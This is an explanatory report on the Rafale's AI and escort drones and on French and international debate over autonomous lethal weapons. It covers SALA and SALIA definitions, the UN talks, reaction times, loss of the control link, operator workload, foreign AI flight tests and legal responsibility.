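Standards bodies are still preparing common standards for aviation AI. Dassault Aviation's *Presentation of the White Paper “The Contribution of Artificial Intelligence (AI)”* (2025) mentions work by BNAE and EUROCAE, with the DGA and AMIAD among those involved. Neither Dassault nor Thales has cited a finished standard that the Rafale's AI has met, or published a test for whether a system counts as "controlled" or "supervised".

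The DGA has to qualify each Rafale standard before the forces can rely on it. The Talios software in F4.3 is likely to be an early case, and to accept it the agency will have to decide how many missed targets and false alerts it can tolerate. It may never publish those limits, since an enemy could learn from them how well its camouflage has to work.

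## Who decides to use force: the views and the evidence

Even if the DGA accepts software that finds targets reliably, someone still has to decide whether to attack them. France has not published a firing rule for the F5 or its drones. Its general policy rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human control (SALIA). Some French legislators fear that too much human control would slow the forces down, while the Red Cross and campaign groups want binding international limits.

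### Where France draws the line

In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised that "Terminator" would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020) records. The government said it would not use lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA, in the French acronym). Two years later the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the minister, gave detailed definitions in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021).

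The committee defines a SALA as a weapon programmed so that it can change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the limits set for its use. It can then act without a commander having assessed the situation. With a SALIA, a commander assesses the situation first and may then assign critical tasks, such as identifying and engaging a target, to the machine for a limited time and area. A SALIA must also have safeguards that stop it from exceeding its limits and stop commanders from giving up their role.

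The French ban on SALA is narrower than it sounds. In 2020 two deputies, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, defined SALA as weapons that can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy any radar of a certain type in a given area within the next 20 minutes, and the drone picks the radar and fires. The drone is a SALA under the deputies' definition but could be an acceptable SALIA under the committee's. French policy therefore does not require a person to approve every shot. Dassault describes the stealth drone as having a "man-in-the-loop", which may be more human control than the policy requires.

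The committee objects to SALA mainly because they would break the chain of command. It also objects that they would violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how it uses its armed forces, and would give no assurance of respecting the laws of war. The forces had little use for such weapons, according to a 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale.

The committee wants commanders to set the objective, the limits in time and space, and the rules of engagement for every SALIA mission. Only the chain of command could change the objective or cancel the mission, and it would have to approve any new limits explicitly, however urgent the situation. One SALIA could not give another a mission that goes beyond the original limits. That would restrict the drones Thales has in mind, which would reorganise among themselves during a mission.

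The opinion is only advisory. ActuIA reports that the ministry promised to study it and condemned any wish to "develop, use or export" fully autonomous weapons, which it defined in the committee's narrow sense. Parliament could have gone further in the 2023 programming law. *Amendement n° DN549* (Chatelain and Bayou, 2023) would have required new drones always to remain under human supervision, but its sponsors withdrew it. *Amendement n° DN411* (Roussel, Bourouaha and colleagues) sought a parliamentary debate and faster talks on banning SALA, but nobody moved it.

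### The case for delegating more

In *The Drone War* (July 2026), senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc urged France to build its conventional forces around robots. They accept that people should keep meaningful control, but reject "constraints that are incompatible with operational realities". They write that the operator of a SALIA may now be "on the loop", setting the conditions in advance, rather than "in the loop", approving each engagement. They also argue that because some attacks, notably by drones, could be too fast or too large for people alone to stop, "no area of research should be ruled out from a defensive perspective".

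The senators point out that France already uses "fire-and-forget" missiles, which nobody can redirect after launch. The comparison is limited because a person normally chooses the missile's target before firing it, whereas a drone that searches an area and selects its own target takes that decision away from the crew. The senators' argument is also mainly about defence, while the Rafale's drones are meant to attack air defences.

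Jamming is the other argument for delegation. The Sénat's full report describes a strip about 20 km wide along the Ukrainian front where jamming blocks nearly all radio and satellite navigation signals. Drones there need more and more autonomy to work at all. But a drone can navigate without satellites, or follow a target its operator has chosen, and still not decide for itself what to attack.

French officers have been more cautious in public. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du général d’armée aérienne Jérôme Bellanger* (2025), the air force's chief of staff calls AI in drones "the revolution within the revolution" and wants French forces to observe, decide and act much faster than their adversary. He is describing faster analysis to help commanders decide, which does not require a machine to fire by itself. FMES (2025), a French think tank, asks how France can respect its ethical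 limits without naively letting competitors take a potentially decisive lead.

### The case for binding limits

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It wants the rest restricted by type of target, duration, area and scale. Under the ICRC's proposal, a drone that attacks only military radars could therefore be legal, but with tight limits on where and for how long it could operate. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

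One reason for such limits is that human approval can become a formality. The French ethics committee also warns that operators may come to trust the machine blindly and lose the ability to question its suggestions, and it cites ICRC work on how people become less alert and struggle to take back control. The committee recommends training, testing and clear orders, while the ICRC wants international law to set limits that a government cannot relax by itself.

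Campaigners add that time is short. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. The French committee wrote in 2021 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The war has changed a great deal since then, but the campaigners and the committee also define autonomous weapons differently.

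### The UN talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. They agreed on a text in September 2026. However, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November, which could have launched treaty negotiations.

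Seven countries proposed doing so: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Under the consensus rule, one objection was enough to block agreement. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations.

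On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners said the mandate was watered down (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

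France will therefore probably hold its first escort drone trial, planned for around 2028, before any new treaty is in force. Existing law still applies, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires France to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The ethics committee wants this review to continue throughout a weapon's life, because a software update can change what the weapon does.

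### Is there time to ask a person?

Two aircraft flying straight at each other from 40 km apart, each at 270 metres per second, would meet after about 74 seconds. A missile fired from the same distance at 1,000 metres per second would reach one of the oncoming aircraft in about 31 seconds. These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements from the Rafale.

| | Approaching aircraft | Approaching missile |
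|---|---|---|
| Time until they meet | 74 s | 31 s |
| Detecting and identifying it | 15 s | 15 s |
| Sending the data to the crew | 3 s | 3 s |
| Crew's judgement | 20 s | 20 s |
| Time left to act | 36 s | None (7 s too late) |

The crew can decide what to do about the aircraft while it is still 19 km away, although their own missile also needs time to reach it. They cannot spend 20 seconds deciding how to respond to the incoming missile. This time limit supports the senators' case for automatic defences, but not for letting a drone choose its own targets on the ground, because a radar site does not move towards the drone.

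Faster software can also give people more time. If it cut detection and identification from 15 seconds to 5, the crew would have 10 more seconds to make the decision themselves. They might need that time, because people make terrible mistakes when rushed. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down on the captain's order, killing all 290 people on board.

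Simulator trials could show which engagements leave no time for approval. They would have to measure how long Rafale crews take to decide and how often they choose wrongly, then compare the crews' errors with those of an automatic system in the same situations.

### What a drone does when it loses contact

If the drone loses contact, returning to base is usually the safest choice for people on the ground, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone just by jamming the link. The drone could instead continue without permission to fire, gathering information until it regains contact. It would still be useful as a scout but could not destroy a radar that threatens the Rafale.

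In a pre-authorised attack, the crew approves a target before the drone loses contact. The drone can then continue its mission, but the approval becomes less reliable with every minute. In 10 minutes, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 8 km, so a launcher may have left or a bus may have arrived. An approval for one radar at one location, valid for two minutes, leaves the drone much less discretion than an approval for any radar in a large area, valid for an hour. Both approvals could count as human control under the French definition of a SALIA.

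The Comité d’éthique de la défense lists possible safeguards, including permanent communication, a recall command and self-destruction if the link fails. Some of these suit a stealth drone poorly, because it may have to stay silent to avoid detection, and destroying an expensive aircraft whenever an enemy jams it would be wasteful. An automatic return with the weapons locked looks like the better default. The crew could authorise an attack in advance when the target is fixed and the delay is short.

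France could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the drone's default behaviour and how long an approval can last. Testers could then cut the link after approval, move the target or drive civilian vehicles into the area, and count how often the drone correctly holds its fire.

### How many drones can one crew supervise?

Experiments give only a rough idea of how many drones one person can supervise. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. Both an autopilot and automatic sound alerts improved the pilots' performance. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel who each supervised 8, 12 or 16 highly automated simulated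 missiles and redirected them to new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness deteriorated significantly.

The Navy personnel in the study sat at a screen and did not have to fly a fighter or avoid being shot down, so their results do not show that a Rafale crew could handle 12 drones. Performance also appeared to fall once people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If flying the Rafale takes up half of a pilot's time, that leaves 20 per cent for the drones, or 12 seconds a minute. At 20 seconds per decision, the pilot could not properly check even one target a minute. A second crew member would help, but many Rafales are single-seaters.

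The number of drones therefore matters less than the number of decisions they require from the crew. A pilot might manage four drones that only detect radars, but struggle with two that keep proposing attacks. To check whether approval has become a formality, testers could add wrong targets to the drones' proposals and count how many the crew rejects. If crews catch 9 out of 10 errors with one drone but only 5 out of 10 with four, they are no longer supervising the four effectively.

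### What AI pilots have shown abroad

The best-known tests were flown in the United States on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The AI then fought simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots on board could take over but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won.

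Sweden tested AI in longer-range combat between 28 May and 3 June 2025, when Centaur, an AI made by the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter three times. It manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board, and the AI had no authority to release a weapon.

Drone wingmen are also making progress. Two US Air Force prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A's mission software followed commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours. In an Australian test in December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied the target's position, and the crew of an E-7A surveillance aircraft authorised the shot.

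These flights leave little doubt that software can handle a combat aircraft and carry out a person's orders. They are weak evidence that software can choose targets lawfully, because the organisers had selected the opponents in advance and kept civilians away. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and call off the attack if circumstances change. A drone that recognises a military radar by its signal has done only part of the first task, because the signal does not show who is near the antenna.

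A more relevant test would mix military radars with civilian ones, decoys and simulated bystanders in places the software has not seen. Testers would need many trials to measure rare errors, and should compare the results with those of human crews given the same information.

### Who answers for a mistake

The French Comité d'éthique de la défense says that a SALIA is a thing and cannot be responsible for anything. The people who authorise its use remain liable if that use violates the law of armed conflict or French criminal law. Military leaders, under the authority of the president and the government, are responsible for the forces' operations.

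This is harder to apply to a real error. If a drone destroyed a civilian radar, the cause might be the limits the commander set, the crew's hurried approval, Dassault's software or a flaw that the DGA missed when it qualified the system. The committee gives a similar example of Phalanx, a US naval gun system that can detect and engage threats without human intervention. If it shot down a harmless aircraft, investigators would have to ask who deployed it there, whether they knew the risks, and whether its designers had documented them.

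Perhaps none of the people involved committed a crime, because war crimes generally require intent, and a commander who relied in good faith on approved software may not have had any. The state could still owe compensation, but campaigners have reason to worry that when responsibility is spread across many people, none of them will be held responsible in practice. The blame could equally fall on the pilot who pressed the button, even if the pilot had only a few seconds and no way to check the software's proposal.

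The committee recommends that France formally set out each person's responsibilities, from design to use, and qualify critical functions in a way that allows investigation after an incident. For the Rafale's drones, that would mean naming, before they enter service, who sets the limits of an attack and who may approve it. The drones would also have to record what their sensors detected, what the software proposed and what the crew could see when they approved the attack.
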